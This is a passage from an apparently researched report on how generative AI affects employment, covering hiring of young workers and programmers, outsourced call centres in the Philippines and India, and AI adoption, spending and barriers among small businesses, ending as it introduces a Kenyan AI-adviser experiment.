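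The Danish study asked workers whether their employer encourages them to use AI chatbots, provides them with one or offers training. It did not measure whether a chatbot answers the firm's customers. A telecoms company that automated half of its customer enquiries but had no policy on staff use would count as a workplace that does not encourage chatbots. The results are therefore good evidence about AI that helps staff, but much weaker evidence about AI that answers customers in their place.

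The sample may also miss the hardest-hit workplaces, because it includes only those that still employed people in these occupations in June 2024. A workplace that had closed its support desk by then could not appear as a customer support workplace. The estimates for each occupation are also much less precise than the overall result.

### An experiment of sorts with programmers

The best attempt to isolate AI's effect on hiring concerns programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms and their use of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring more and had larger, more technical workforces, so simply comparing firms with and without it would have mixed those differences with Copilot's effect.

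The researchers used the dates when firms review their software purchases. Firms set these dates in advance for reasons unrelated to AI or hiring, so one firm may have had a review soon after Copilot came out and a similar firm much later. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year. Departures and the total number of technical staff did not change. Most of the reduction was in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code.

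The result shows that AI can cut hiring sharply before total employment changes. It does not apply directly to customer service, because it concerns an assistant for programmers rather than a tool that answers customers.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Workers | Latest data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Employment gap of 19% |
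| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | Americans aged 22–25 and 30–49 | September 2026 | Occupations and age groups | Relative fall of 7–12%, little change in level |
| Frank and colleagues | Americans at risk of unemployment | 2025 | Before and after ChatGPT | Risk rose before, not after |
| Borri and colleagues | Vacancies at listed American firms | 2026 | More and less exposed firms | 2–3% lower growth in postings |
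| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 occupations | December 2024 | Workplaces and workers with and without chatbots | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Raymond and Dillon | Technical staff at multinationals | One year after adoption | Firms with different review dates | Hiring down 29%, total staff unchanged |

Many of these results can be true at once. A firm that hires fewer beginners but keeps its existing staff will show a large drop in hiring, a smaller one in young people's employment, hardly any in total employment and none in pay. Studies that measure earnings are the least likely to find an early effect, because employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay.

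The period also matters, because the Danish data end in December 2024, when the best chatbots were much weaker than today's, and the payroll gap has kept growing since. Differences between the two countries probably matter less, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and young people's share of employment also fell in Danish jobs exposed to AI.

The most serious disagreement is about adoption. If AI caused the fall in young people's employment, the fall should have been larger at firms that use AI, but in Denmark it was not. Firms are anonymous in the US payroll data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in states that use it little. This supports a role for AI, but states with heavy AI use also have more technology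 firms and differ in many other ways.

### Which comparison would isolate AI?

A good test for customer service would copy the study of programmers. Many firms rent their call-centre software on contracts that run for several years. Some of these contracts came up for renewal just after the supplier had added an AI agent, while others had two years left. If the dates have nothing to do with how business is going, the firms with late renewals show what would have happened without AI:

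effect of AI = change in service hours at early renewers – change at late renewers

Suppose hours fall by 12% at firms with early renewals and by 7% at firms with late ones. The 7% reflects interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and everything else that affected both groups, and the five-point difference is the effect of renewing early. If half of the early group and none of the late group switched on the AI agent, the effect at firms that used it is five points divided by one half, or ten points. This is the same adjustment for take-up as in the Alibaba experiment.

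The researchers would have to count hours worked by contractors, including those abroad. Otherwise they could mistake offshoring for automation or miss cuts at a contractor. They would also need the number of customer contacts, since a firm may need fewer service workers because it has lost customers.

Even this comparison could understate AI's effect on service jobs. If firms with AI agents win customers from firms without them, those competitors may cut service jobs. Firms with late renewals may also stop hiring because they expect to automate soon.

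## What is happening to outsourced call centres in India, the Philippines and elsewhere?

Call centres in the Philippines are still adding workers, but the industry is growing at about half its average rate over the past decade. Worldwide, call-centre employment has fallen since the end of 2023, but the losses began in high-income countries. India's exports of business services have grown strongly, though the industry's association says AI is putting Indian call centres under pressure.

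### Why the work moved abroad

Companies began moving large amounts of call-centre work abroad in the late 1990s and early 2000s to cut costs, according to *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Call-centre workers in the Philippines earn $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. The Philippines overtook India as the largest call-centre employer in 2010, with more than half a million workers, according to the news site Context.

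Low pay also weakens the case for replacing these workers with chatbots. Assuming a 160-hour month, a six-minute contact costs between 15 cents and $1.22 in Philippine wages, compared with $2.15 at the American median. Fin's chatbot costs 99 cents per resolution, which is more than most of the Philippine range. Clients may still save money, because they pay the contractor's price, which is higher than the wage, but they would save more by automating contacts that American staff handle. This may be why the job losses started in richer countries.

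### Who keeps the saving from AI?

That depends on the contract. Outsourcing companies can charge by the hour, by the worker or by the result, such as a resolved contact.

Suppose a contractor resolves 160,000 contacts a month at six minutes each. Ignoring time spent waiting for calls, that takes 16,000 hours, or 100 full-time workers. Each hour costs the contractor $8. It charges $12 an hour, $1,920 per worker or $1.20 per contact, so all three contracts bring in $192,000. The contractor then spends $10,000 a month on an AI assistant that cuts the hours needed by 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

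| Contract | Client pays per month | Contractor's profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any of the three, before AI | $192,000 | $64,000 |
| By the hour | $153,600 | $41,200 |
| By the worker, team stays at 100 | $192,000 | $54,000 |
| By the worker, client cuts team to 80 | $153,600 | $41,200 |
| By the resolved contact | $192,000 | $79,600 |

If the contractor is paid by the hour, the client gets the whole saving and the contractor loses money by buying the software. A contractor paid by result keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower price, and any price above about $1.10 per contact would still leave the contractor better off than before.

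Payment by result is riskier for the contractor if the client installs its own chatbot. If the chatbot takes the quick contacts and the rest average 7.2 minutes, as at the large desk described above, the contractor's profit per contact falls from 40 cents to 24. A contractor paid by the hour would still earn $4 an hour, but would sell fewer hours.

AI is reducing the number of hours that Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre contractors, can bill, and a broker wrote in a report that the French company "finances its own deflation", according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance "finance sa propre déflation" selon TP ICAP Midcap*. In the Philippines, clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* (2026).

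Teleperformance aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Its revenue was €2,532 million in the third quarter of 2026 (ABC Bourse, 2026), so the target is about 1.6% of annual revenue. The company now expects its revenue to fall in 2026, according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance abaisse ses prévisions pour 2026* (2026), but has kept its targets for profit margin and cash flow (Teleperformance, 2026). The chief executive of TaskUs, another contractor, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%, though TaskUs has an interest in persuading clients that it can deliver such savings.

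### Is employment rising or falling?

Two widely cited accounts seem to conflict. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call centres around the world were shrinking, while Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the industry abroad to expand.

| | Revelio Labs | Slok |
|---|---|---|
| Place | World | Philippines |
| Who counts | Call-centre workers | The whole IT and outsourcing industry |
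| Source | Workforce data, largely from online profiles | The industry association's annual count |
| Period | 2009 to about mid-2026 | 2016 to 2025 |
| Result | 5.3% below the peak of December 2023 | Nearly doubled, to 2 million |

Revelio Labs compared headcount at the end of each of 70 quarters with headcount a year earlier. It was lower only in the latest eight quarters, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

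Slok's figure of 2 million, which Fortune China also used, is too high for call centres alone. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) counted about 1.9 million workers across the whole industry in 2025. Contact centres and related office services employed 1.68 million of them, about 60,000 more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

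The industry's growth also gives little support to Slok's claim that AI is "fueling its expansion". Employment was growing for years before ChatGPT came out. It nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, an average increase of 7–8% a year, but grew only about 4% in 2025.

Jobs can decline globally while growing in the Philippines. The 60,000 jobs added there are less than half the 130,180 lost in the United States, as described above. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers an occupation and the Philippine figure an industry, and it doesn't show that any particular job moved between the two countries. According to the Korean news site Newsway (2026), Goldman Sachs also found that job growth had slowed most clearly in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States, particularly in call centres and entry-level jobs.

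Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while other office work grew. The Philippines is a middle-income country, but its industry reports growth. Job losses in other middle-income countries could explain the difference. Jamaica, for example, is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs, according to Sharma's *QA* (2026).

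The data could also understate recent employment, because many call-centre workers have no online profile and new recruits may be slow to create one. But that problem should affect other office workers too, so it can't easily explain why call centres fell behind them. For the Philippines, the association's direct count is probably the better guide to the number of jobs, although the association promotes the industry.

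Slok's other argument is weaker because it compares current unemployment with that of 2021, a pandemic year, and because call centres are too small to move national unemployment much. In a post from August, Apollo (2026) puts unemployment at about 5% in the Philippines and about 6% in India, both well below their 2021 levels. If Philippine contact centres lost 5.3% of their workers, about 89,000 people, and none found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points in a labour force of roughly 50 million.

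### Slower growth in the Philippines

In July 2026 IBPAP cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. At the lower figure, the industry would employ fewer people than it did in 2025. The table uses the association's figures, as reported in *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026), and its last column divides revenue by workers.

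| Year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40.0 billion | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | 1.96 million | $42.3 billion | $21,600 |
| 2027, forecast | 1.99 million | $45.3 billion | $22,800 |
| 2028, worst case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |
| 2028, best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker is 11–12% above its 2025 level in both scenarios for 2028, so the gap of 290,000 jobs between them comes almost entirely from how much work the industry wins. IBPAP (2026) says the best case will require better training and a move into more specialised services.

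AI is only one reason for the lower target. Cruz reports that clients are taking longer to decide on offshore investments as rivals such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia grow. The Straits Times reports that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so the association may have corrected an unrealistic plan. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also make clients postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

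Reports about individual contractors are mixed. Nearshore Americas reports that Concentrix, a large contractor, expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City. TTEC, another contractor, has allegedly put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on "floating status", which lets Philippine employers suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees say the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Unions say the practice affects thousands of workers and attracts little attention. If employers still include suspended workers in their headcount, the industry's employment figures will be slow to show a fall in demand.

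### Rising exports and fewer support roles in India

India's outsourcing industry, including IT, employs about 6 million people, according to Outsource Accelerator. Exports of business services have risen to 3.3% of India's GDP, more than double their share before the pandemic, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). Business services cover much more than call centres, and exports can grow without more workers.

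Figures for customer support alone look worse. Many foreign companies run their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, instead of hiring contractors. Customer support roles there fell steeply in 2025, though by less than the 41.7% drop in procurement roles, according to Business Standard's *AI reshapes non-tech GCC jobs as routine roles see sharp declines* (2026). This seems to conflict with the view of AMRO, an economic research body for East and South-East Asia, that such in-house centres are less exposed to automation. But AMRO was referring to specialised work, and routine support may be just as exposed in a company's own office as at a contractor.

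In November 2026 Nasscom, India's technology industry association, said that contact centres faced "structural pressure" as customers served themselves. It also said that revenue growth was becoming less tied to headcount growth and that some clients were bringing work back in-house, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Nasscom has little reason to exaggerate the problems of the industry it represents.

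### How AI can add offshore jobs

AI can make overseas workers more useful by removing language barriers. Rogelberg cites earlier research by Brynjolfsson that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. That result concerns goods, but the shopping platform's chat translation and the software company's suggested replies, both described above, similarly helped service workers in the Philippines. Software that changes a worker's accent during a call could help too. Clients might therefore hire more people abroad, but the researchers did not measure whether any did.

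Slok relies on a broader argument, the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If AI makes each contact cheaper, companies may offer so much more service that they need more workers. In the contract example, AI cuts the labour per contact by 20%, so the number of contacts would have to rise by 25% to keep all 100 workers busy. The Philippine figures don't show whether this is happening, because they cover workers and revenue, not contacts.

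Philippine employment could also rise if companies moved existing work there from richer countries, even while people handled fewer contacts overall.

### How AI can remove offshore jobs

Chatbots can remove these jobs by answering customers directly, and Klarna says it uses fewer contractors' workers as a result.

AI also reduces how much a company saves by moving work abroad. Suppose an American company would pay $21.52 an hour in wages at home or $12 an hour to a contractor abroad. If it needs 16,000 hours of work a month, moving that work abroad saves about $152,000 a month. If AI cuts the work to 12,800 hours, the saving falls to about $122,000, but managing a distant supplier may be just as much trouble. This fits Nasscom's observation that AI is narrowing the advantage of cheap labour.

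Studies suggest that AI could replace many jobs in the Philippines. An International Monetary Fund paper found that call centres had the country's highest share of jobs at risk of displacement, and that the most exposed workers were women in well-paid service jobs, according to The Manila Times (2026). The World Bank considers the country's risk high for its income level, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). Neither assessment measures how many jobs AI has already replaced.

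### Where do the workers go?

Few people who leave call centres move into better-paid office work. Revelio Labs found that, among those who changed jobs in middle-income countries, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data. Median pay rose by 7–13% in those moves. Half of all those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

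Of every 1,000 people who moved, about 108 therefore reached one of the better-paid fields, about 500 stayed in similar work, and about 390 did something else. Not all of them were displaced, since many people leave call centres by choice. Those who lose their jobs may do worse, and the figures exclude people who found no new job.

For many workers, a call centre is also a first office job. According to an International Labour Organization working paper summarised by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but a disproportionate number are entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into lasting, decent work. Even a small national job loss could therefore remove an important way into such work for these groups. The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships, because recruits usually learn on the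 simple tasks that chatbots now take over.

Countries that hoped to follow the Philippines face the same question. Militzer (2026) writes in *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* that AI is challenging earlier ideas about how outsourcing could create jobs for young Africans.

### Forecasts for 2030

Industry analysts expect AI to affect roughly 1 million outsourcing jobs in India and the Philippines by 2030, according to Outsource Accelerator's summary of a report by the broadcaster CNA. That is about one in eight of the 8 million jobs in the two countries' outsourcing industries, including IT. They also expect "disruption" for 2 to 3 million workers.

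Neither number is a forecast of job losses, because "affected" covers both service workers who start using an AI assistant and those whose employers replace them with a chatbot. IBPAP's range for the Philippines in 2028 runs from 50,000 fewer jobs than in 2025 to 240,000 more. This range is more useful because it counts jobs, and anyone can check it against the association's later figures.

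## How many small and medium-sized firms use AI, and what stops the others?

By December 2025, 17.7% of small American firms had paid for an AI service at least once, according to JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026). In a 2026 survey by Intuit, which owns the accounting software QuickBooks, about 70% of UK businesses said they used AI regularly (Worsfold, *Britain’s AI ambitions are growing, but are businesses keeping pace?*). Most of the gap between these figures comes from what each organisation measured and whom it asked. Official surveys put AI use at about 22% of American firms in July 2026 and 32% of British firms early that year. More than half of the British firms that don't use AI say it is not relevant to them.

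### Six figures for one country

Estimates vary just as widely within the United Kingdom. The government's figure comes from *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), which is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports the main results. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave firms a list of AI technologies and asked which they used. Enterprise Nation, a support network for small firms, published *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, and AcademicJobs reports a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce.

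| Survey | Firms | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Enterprise Nation | Micro and small | Regular use | 21% |
| ONS | 0–9 employees | Any technology on the list | 28% |
| UK government | All sizes | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| ONS | 10 or more employees | Any technology on the list | 35% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Fewer than 250 employees | "Actively deploying" AI | 54% |
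| Intuit | Mainly small and medium-sized | Regular use | About 70% |

Enterprise Nation and Intuit both report regular use, so their definitions can't easily explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points. They probably reached different kinds of firms. Enterprise Nation's figure comes from 1,320 micro and small businesses, according to SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. Owners who like technology may also be more willing to answer questions about it, particularly when a software company asks.

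The government and ONS results are the best guide to the British rate because they agree closely and come from bodies with no software to sell. Even the ONS got replies from only 27% of the firms it contacted, though that was more than 38,000 firms.

Firms that use AI often use it lightly. Only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees told the ONS that they used it extensively. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 6% of all firms had built AI into daily work across the business.

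### How the question changes the American figure

The main American source is a Census Bureau survey sent to about 1.2 million employers, each of them every 12 weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that use by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Goldschlag also notes that it is unclear whether a business that uses AI only to automate customer service should count, so a shop with a chatbot could have answered no.

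The Census Bureau now asks about AI "in any of its business functions". The measured rate nearly doubled to 18% when the Bureau changed the question, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Combining the old and new figures in one series would therefore show a sudden boom that did not happen.

The rate rises again if employees' own use counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers used AI at 23% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, while 18% of firms used it in at least one business function. An employee may, for example, draft replies to customers in ChatGPT without telling the owner.

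Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the executive survey's figure for the United States alone is 78%, weighted by employment. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, the adoption rate is 10% unweighted but 91% weighted by employment.

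Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in samples and units of analysis, including this weighting. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate of AI use rose only from 18% to 32%, so weighting seems to account for about 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Much of the rest may come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that firms in the Census survey may still think the question refers to substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use AI. About one in ten Census respondents did not know whether their firm used it.

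### What payments show

Payment records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or interpret anything. JPMorganChase searched the business accounts of 4.6 million small firms for payments to providers of more than 500 AI tools. The share that had ever paid rose from 1.7% in 2019 to 5.2% in January 2023, 8.3% by the end of 2023, 11.6% by the end of 2024 and 17.7% by the end of 2025.

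"Ever paid" is a loose definition, because a firm that bought one month of a writing tool in 2023 and cancelled still counts in 2025. The bank also included providers that had invested substantially in AI, so some of the payments may be for marketing software whose buyers don't think of it as AI. But the bank missed free tools and AI features inside other software, and it would probably miss a subscription the owner pays for from a personal account.

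JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7% is close to the Census Bureau's figure for the same period. This is largely a coincidence. The Census survey covers only firms with employees, while most firms in the bank's data have none. Among those with employees, 26.1% had paid for AI by December 2025, compared with 15.3% of those without. The share of firms with employees must therefore be about:

(17.7 – 15.3) ÷ (26.1 – 15.3) = 0.22, or 22%

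The fairer comparison is between the 26.1% of employers that had ever paid for AI and the 18% that had used it in the past two weeks. The gap probably exists because many firms had tried AI and stopped, or had paid for software they did not regard as AI.

Of the firms that paid for generative AI in 2025, 30% were counted as paying every month, up from 4% at an unspecified earlier date in the bank's series. A firm needed at least 12 payments in the calendar year to be counted, so one that subscribed in April and never missed a month would normally be left out. About a third of all adopters first paid in 2025, so the real share of steady customers is probably higher than 30%.

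### Which firms use it?

Having employees seems to matter more than revenue in whether a firm pays for AI. Among firms with less than $250,000 in annual revenue, 27.6% of those with employees had paid for AI, compared with 14.3% of those without. Even among firms with higher revenue, only 19% of those without employees had paid for it. JPMorganChase suggests that people who work alone lack the time and skills to learn new tools.

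At least part of this gap has a simpler explanation, which is that larger businesses have more people who might pay for AI. If one person working alone has a 15.3% chance of paying for AI, a business with two such people has a 28% chance that at least one does (1 – 0.847² = 0.28). Allen makes a similar point about large firms, which are more likely to have someone using AI even if it matters less to the business.

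AI use varies widely between industries. In the bank's data, 39.3% of information firms and 30.3% of professional services firms had paid for AI, compared with 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transport and warehousing. About 14% of American retailers used AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That is below the average for all firms, even though shops receive many routine enquiries that chatbots might handle.

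Newer firms adopt AI sooner after starting. Of the firms that started in 2025, 6.5% paid for AI when they began, compared with 1.2% of those that started in 2019. JPMorganChase also reports that the share of paying firms took six months to reach 10% in the 2025 group and 77 months in the 2019 group. That comparison exaggerates the difference between young and old firms, because every group from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% during 2025, counting from the middle of each group's first year. The older firms took longer mainly because cheap, capable tools did not exist for most of that time.

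Owners also differ in how comfortable they are with AI. In a survey by ICIC, an American non-profit, older owners were generally less comfortable with it than younger ones, and women were less comfortable than men. Minority owners reported low comfort about twice as often as other owners. Some of these differences may reflect the size or type of business, since owners of the smallest businesses were also less comfortable. Differences in comfort also may not match differences in use.

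### Is the gap with larger firms closing?

The answer depends on whether one subtracts the two rates or divides them, and the table shows both the difference and the ratio. The 2025 British figures by firm size come from Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). The first American figures come from the same Census survey, as published by the North Carolina Department of Commerce.

| Comparison | Date | Larger firms | Smaller firms | Gap in points | Ratio |
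|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chase customers with and without employees | January 2023 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| | December 2025 | 26.1% | 15.3% | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| British large firms and all firms | Early 2025 | 36% | 16% | 20 | 2.3 |
| | Early 2026 | 52% | 32% | 20 | 1.6 |
| American firms with 250 or more and 1–4 employees | November 2025–February 2026 | 31% | 18% | 13 | 1.7 |
| | May 2026 | 37% | Under 20% | Over 17 | Over 1.8 |

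In the Chase data, the gap in AI adoption nearly doubled in percentage points, even though adoption grew proportionally faster among firms without employees. When both rates start near zero, the gap in points almost has to widen at first, so a wider gap alone does not show that small firms are being left behind.

In early 2026, the typical British firm was a little over a year behind large firms in using AI. The rate for all firms, which is close to the rate for small ones because almost all firms are small, had reached 32%. That was just below the 36% that large firms had reached a year earlier. The estimate is only approximate, because the 2026 report refers to "larger" firms and may group them differently.

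In the United States, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees from December 2025 to May 2026 but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau. The newest figures look better for small firms. The national rate of AI use rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, according to WeWork's analysis in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms, so most of that increase must have come from them. In August, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

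The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge worries that AI may be widening the gap between large and small businesses, rather than between more and less productive ones, because its analysis suggests that scale, not productivity, drives adoption. British government figures do not show the gap between large and small businesses widening from early 2025 to early 2026, when it stayed at 20 points and the ratio fell.

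It is less clear how far small British firms trail those abroad. Enterprise Nation puts them level with firms in the European Union and the United States on comparable measures, but behind those in the Nordic countries, where more than a third of firms use AI. In a comparison of workers cited by the ONS, 43% of Americans and 36% of Britons used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Rates were lower in France, Germany and Italy.

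### Writing and marketing come before customer service

Bonney and colleagues report that among American firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. Firms that use AI most commonly apply it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). More than half of these firms use it in three or fewer functions.

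Customer service is less common. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses answers to the same Census questions, and the department reports that 8% of the state's businesses use AI for customer service, compared with 15% for sales and marketing. If that proportion held nationally, about 28% of American firms with AI would use it for customer service, or 5% of all firms:

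0.18 × 0.52 × 8 ÷ 15 = 0.05

Only some of the firms counted as using AI have a chatbot that answers customers. A shop owner who uses ChatGPT to write a reply to a complaint would count too.

In the British government's 2026 survey, 81% of firms that used AI or planned to do so named administration as a use, and 71% named marketing. A year earlier, 85% of firms using AI had text generation tools, but only 7% had AI agents. Since 16% of all firms used AI, about one in 100 had an AI agent.

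Many more small and medium-sized firms are interested in AI for customer service than use it. According to the analyst firm SMB Group (2026), nearly 40% of firms expect AI to bring value there, both among those still exploring AI and among those that have deployed it. Other uses, such as marketing and finance, seem less attractive to firms that have more experience with AI. Continued interest in customer service among firms that have deployed AI does not show that their chatbots worked.

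### Most firms that pay spend little

The median American small firm that paid for AI spent about $30 a month in 2025, according to JPMorganChase. About 63% of paying firms spent no more than $40, and 16% spent more than $150. Median spending had peaked at around $80 in 2022. It fell because many new customers bought subscriptions of $20 or $30, even though earlier customers increased their spending over time. Among firms that first paid in 2019, for example, spending rose from about $50 a month to $90.

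Thirty dollars a month buys 30 resolved enquiries from Fin, or about one a day. The small online shop in the break-even example above needed 167 a month, which would cost $165. If 16% of paying firms spend more than $150, and no more than 17.7% of firms pay, at most 3% of small firms spend that much on AI of any kind. Some may have a chatbot built into their shop or help-desk software that the bank did not count, but very few small firms can be buying enough chatbot service to start saving money.

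Many firms pay nothing for AI. The ONS found that free software was the most common way to get it in several British industries, including retail, hotels and restaurants. Spending is probably rising, however. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, 2026) reports that British small businesses' spending on AI tools reached a new high in autumn 2026. In the government survey, 65% of firms using or planning to use AI expected larger AI budgets.

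### What non-users say

The most common answer is that AI has nothing to offer them. The British government's categories cover every firm:

| Position | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Says AI is not relevant | 51% | 38% |

Most American firms with no plans to use AI likewise say that it does not apply to their business, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce concludes that lack of relevance is a bigger obstacle than cost.

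For some firms, calling AI irrelevant is sensible. A roofer with ten enquiries a week and no office would gain little from a chatbot. But the share of British firms that called AI irrelevant fell by 13 percentage points, or a quarter, in one year. Their work can hardly have changed that much, so many owners had apparently not known what AI could do for them, or the tools had improved. In ICIC's survey, almost three quarters of American owners who did not use AI said they were held back by a lack of knowledge of new digital tools.

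Surveys differ on how much skills matter. In the government survey, 67% of British firms using AI and 78% of those planning to use it named limited skills, expertise or understanding of possible uses as a barrier. In the ONS survey, a lack of expertise had recently prevented or delayed adoption at no more than about 18% of firms in any size group. The government survey combined several problems in one answer, while the ONS asked only about the past three months. None of these percentages shows how many more firms would use AI if they had the skills.

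About 62% of the firms that told the ONS they lacked expertise were training staff to use AI, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. An owner who has never tried AI may not know which skills are missing. That would also explain why British firms without AI most often cite the lack of a clear business case or proven return (65%), rather than a lack of skills.

Fewer firms are concerned about trust. JPMorganChase cites a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 33% of non-users worried about the quality of the tools and 28% about legal or compliance problems. Air Canada's refund case shows that these worries are reasonable for a firm considering a chatbot.

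### What firms' behaviour suggests

Subscription prices do not seem to be the main obstacle. A basic subscription costs $20–30 a month, and free versions exist. Construction and transport firms face the same prices as consultants but rarely pay for AI. Low-revenue employers are also slightly more likely to have paid than high-revenue employers. Adoption rose quickly as entry prices fell from about $50 to $20, but the tools also became far more useful over the same years, so the price cut does not explain all of the increase.

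Set-up costs are a more plausible barrier for chatbots. A chatbot needs the returns policy, delivery times and product details in writing, and somebody has to keep them up to date, whereas software that writes advertisements works within minutes. HubSpot's onboarding fee of $1,500–3,500 equals roughly four to ten years of the median firm's AI spending. Even without such a fee, four hours of upkeep a month would cost $86 in wages, almost three times the median firm's monthly spending on AI. A large firm can spread this work over thousands of enquiries, but a bakery may have only 20 a day.

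Kristina McElheran, who studies how businesses adopt technology, argues that the biggest barriers may be inertia and the cost of adjusting everything around a new tool, according to MIT Sloan. For example, if a chatbot starts accepting order changes, the kitchen or warehouse needs a way to receive them.

Time and management probably matter too, but the evidence is less direct. Staff don't have to set aside time to learn AI if a colleague already knows it, which may be one reason why employers are ahead in adopting it. The ONS reports that British firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI. But well-managed firms differ in many other ways, so better management would not necessarily lead a firm to adopt it.

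### Training and subsidies

The British government wants more firms to use AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) makes recommendations for several industries, but these are not results from tested programmes.

A before-and-after comparison would make almost any such programme look successful. If 16% of a training course's participants used AI in early 2025 and 32% did a year later, they would only have kept pace with British firms in general. Participants also choose to enrol, so they may be more interested in AI than other owners. A fair test would offer places to a random half of the applicants. It would then wait a year before comparing how many in each half used AI, because many firms try a tool and then drop it.

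Help with writing a chatbot's answers and connecting it to the order system seems the better kind of support to test first. A typical subscription costs about $30 a month, while upkeep takes $86 of staff time, so this help would reduce a firm's costs more than a discount on the software. Neither would persuade an owner who sees no use for a chatbot, and an owner who gets few enquiries may be right that it wouldn't help.

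## Do small firms that adopt AI grow, earn more or employ fewer people?

Small firms that pay for AI every month grow slightly faster than firms that only try it, but AI may not be the reason, because growing firms are also more likely to buy it and keep paying for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving AI, or help with using it, to a random half of the firms in a study. In one such experiment, an AI adviser made no clear difference to the average small business. In another, startups that learned where to use AI earned much more, but most of the gain went to a few of them. There is little sign that small firms are cutting staff because of AI, though some owners say it has let them avoid hiring.

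### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Their businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get an AI adviser on WhatsApp, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, and 318 to get a standard business guide. Owners could ask the adviser anything; one coffee vendor asked how to refuse credit politely. Each reply offered three to five practical suggestions.

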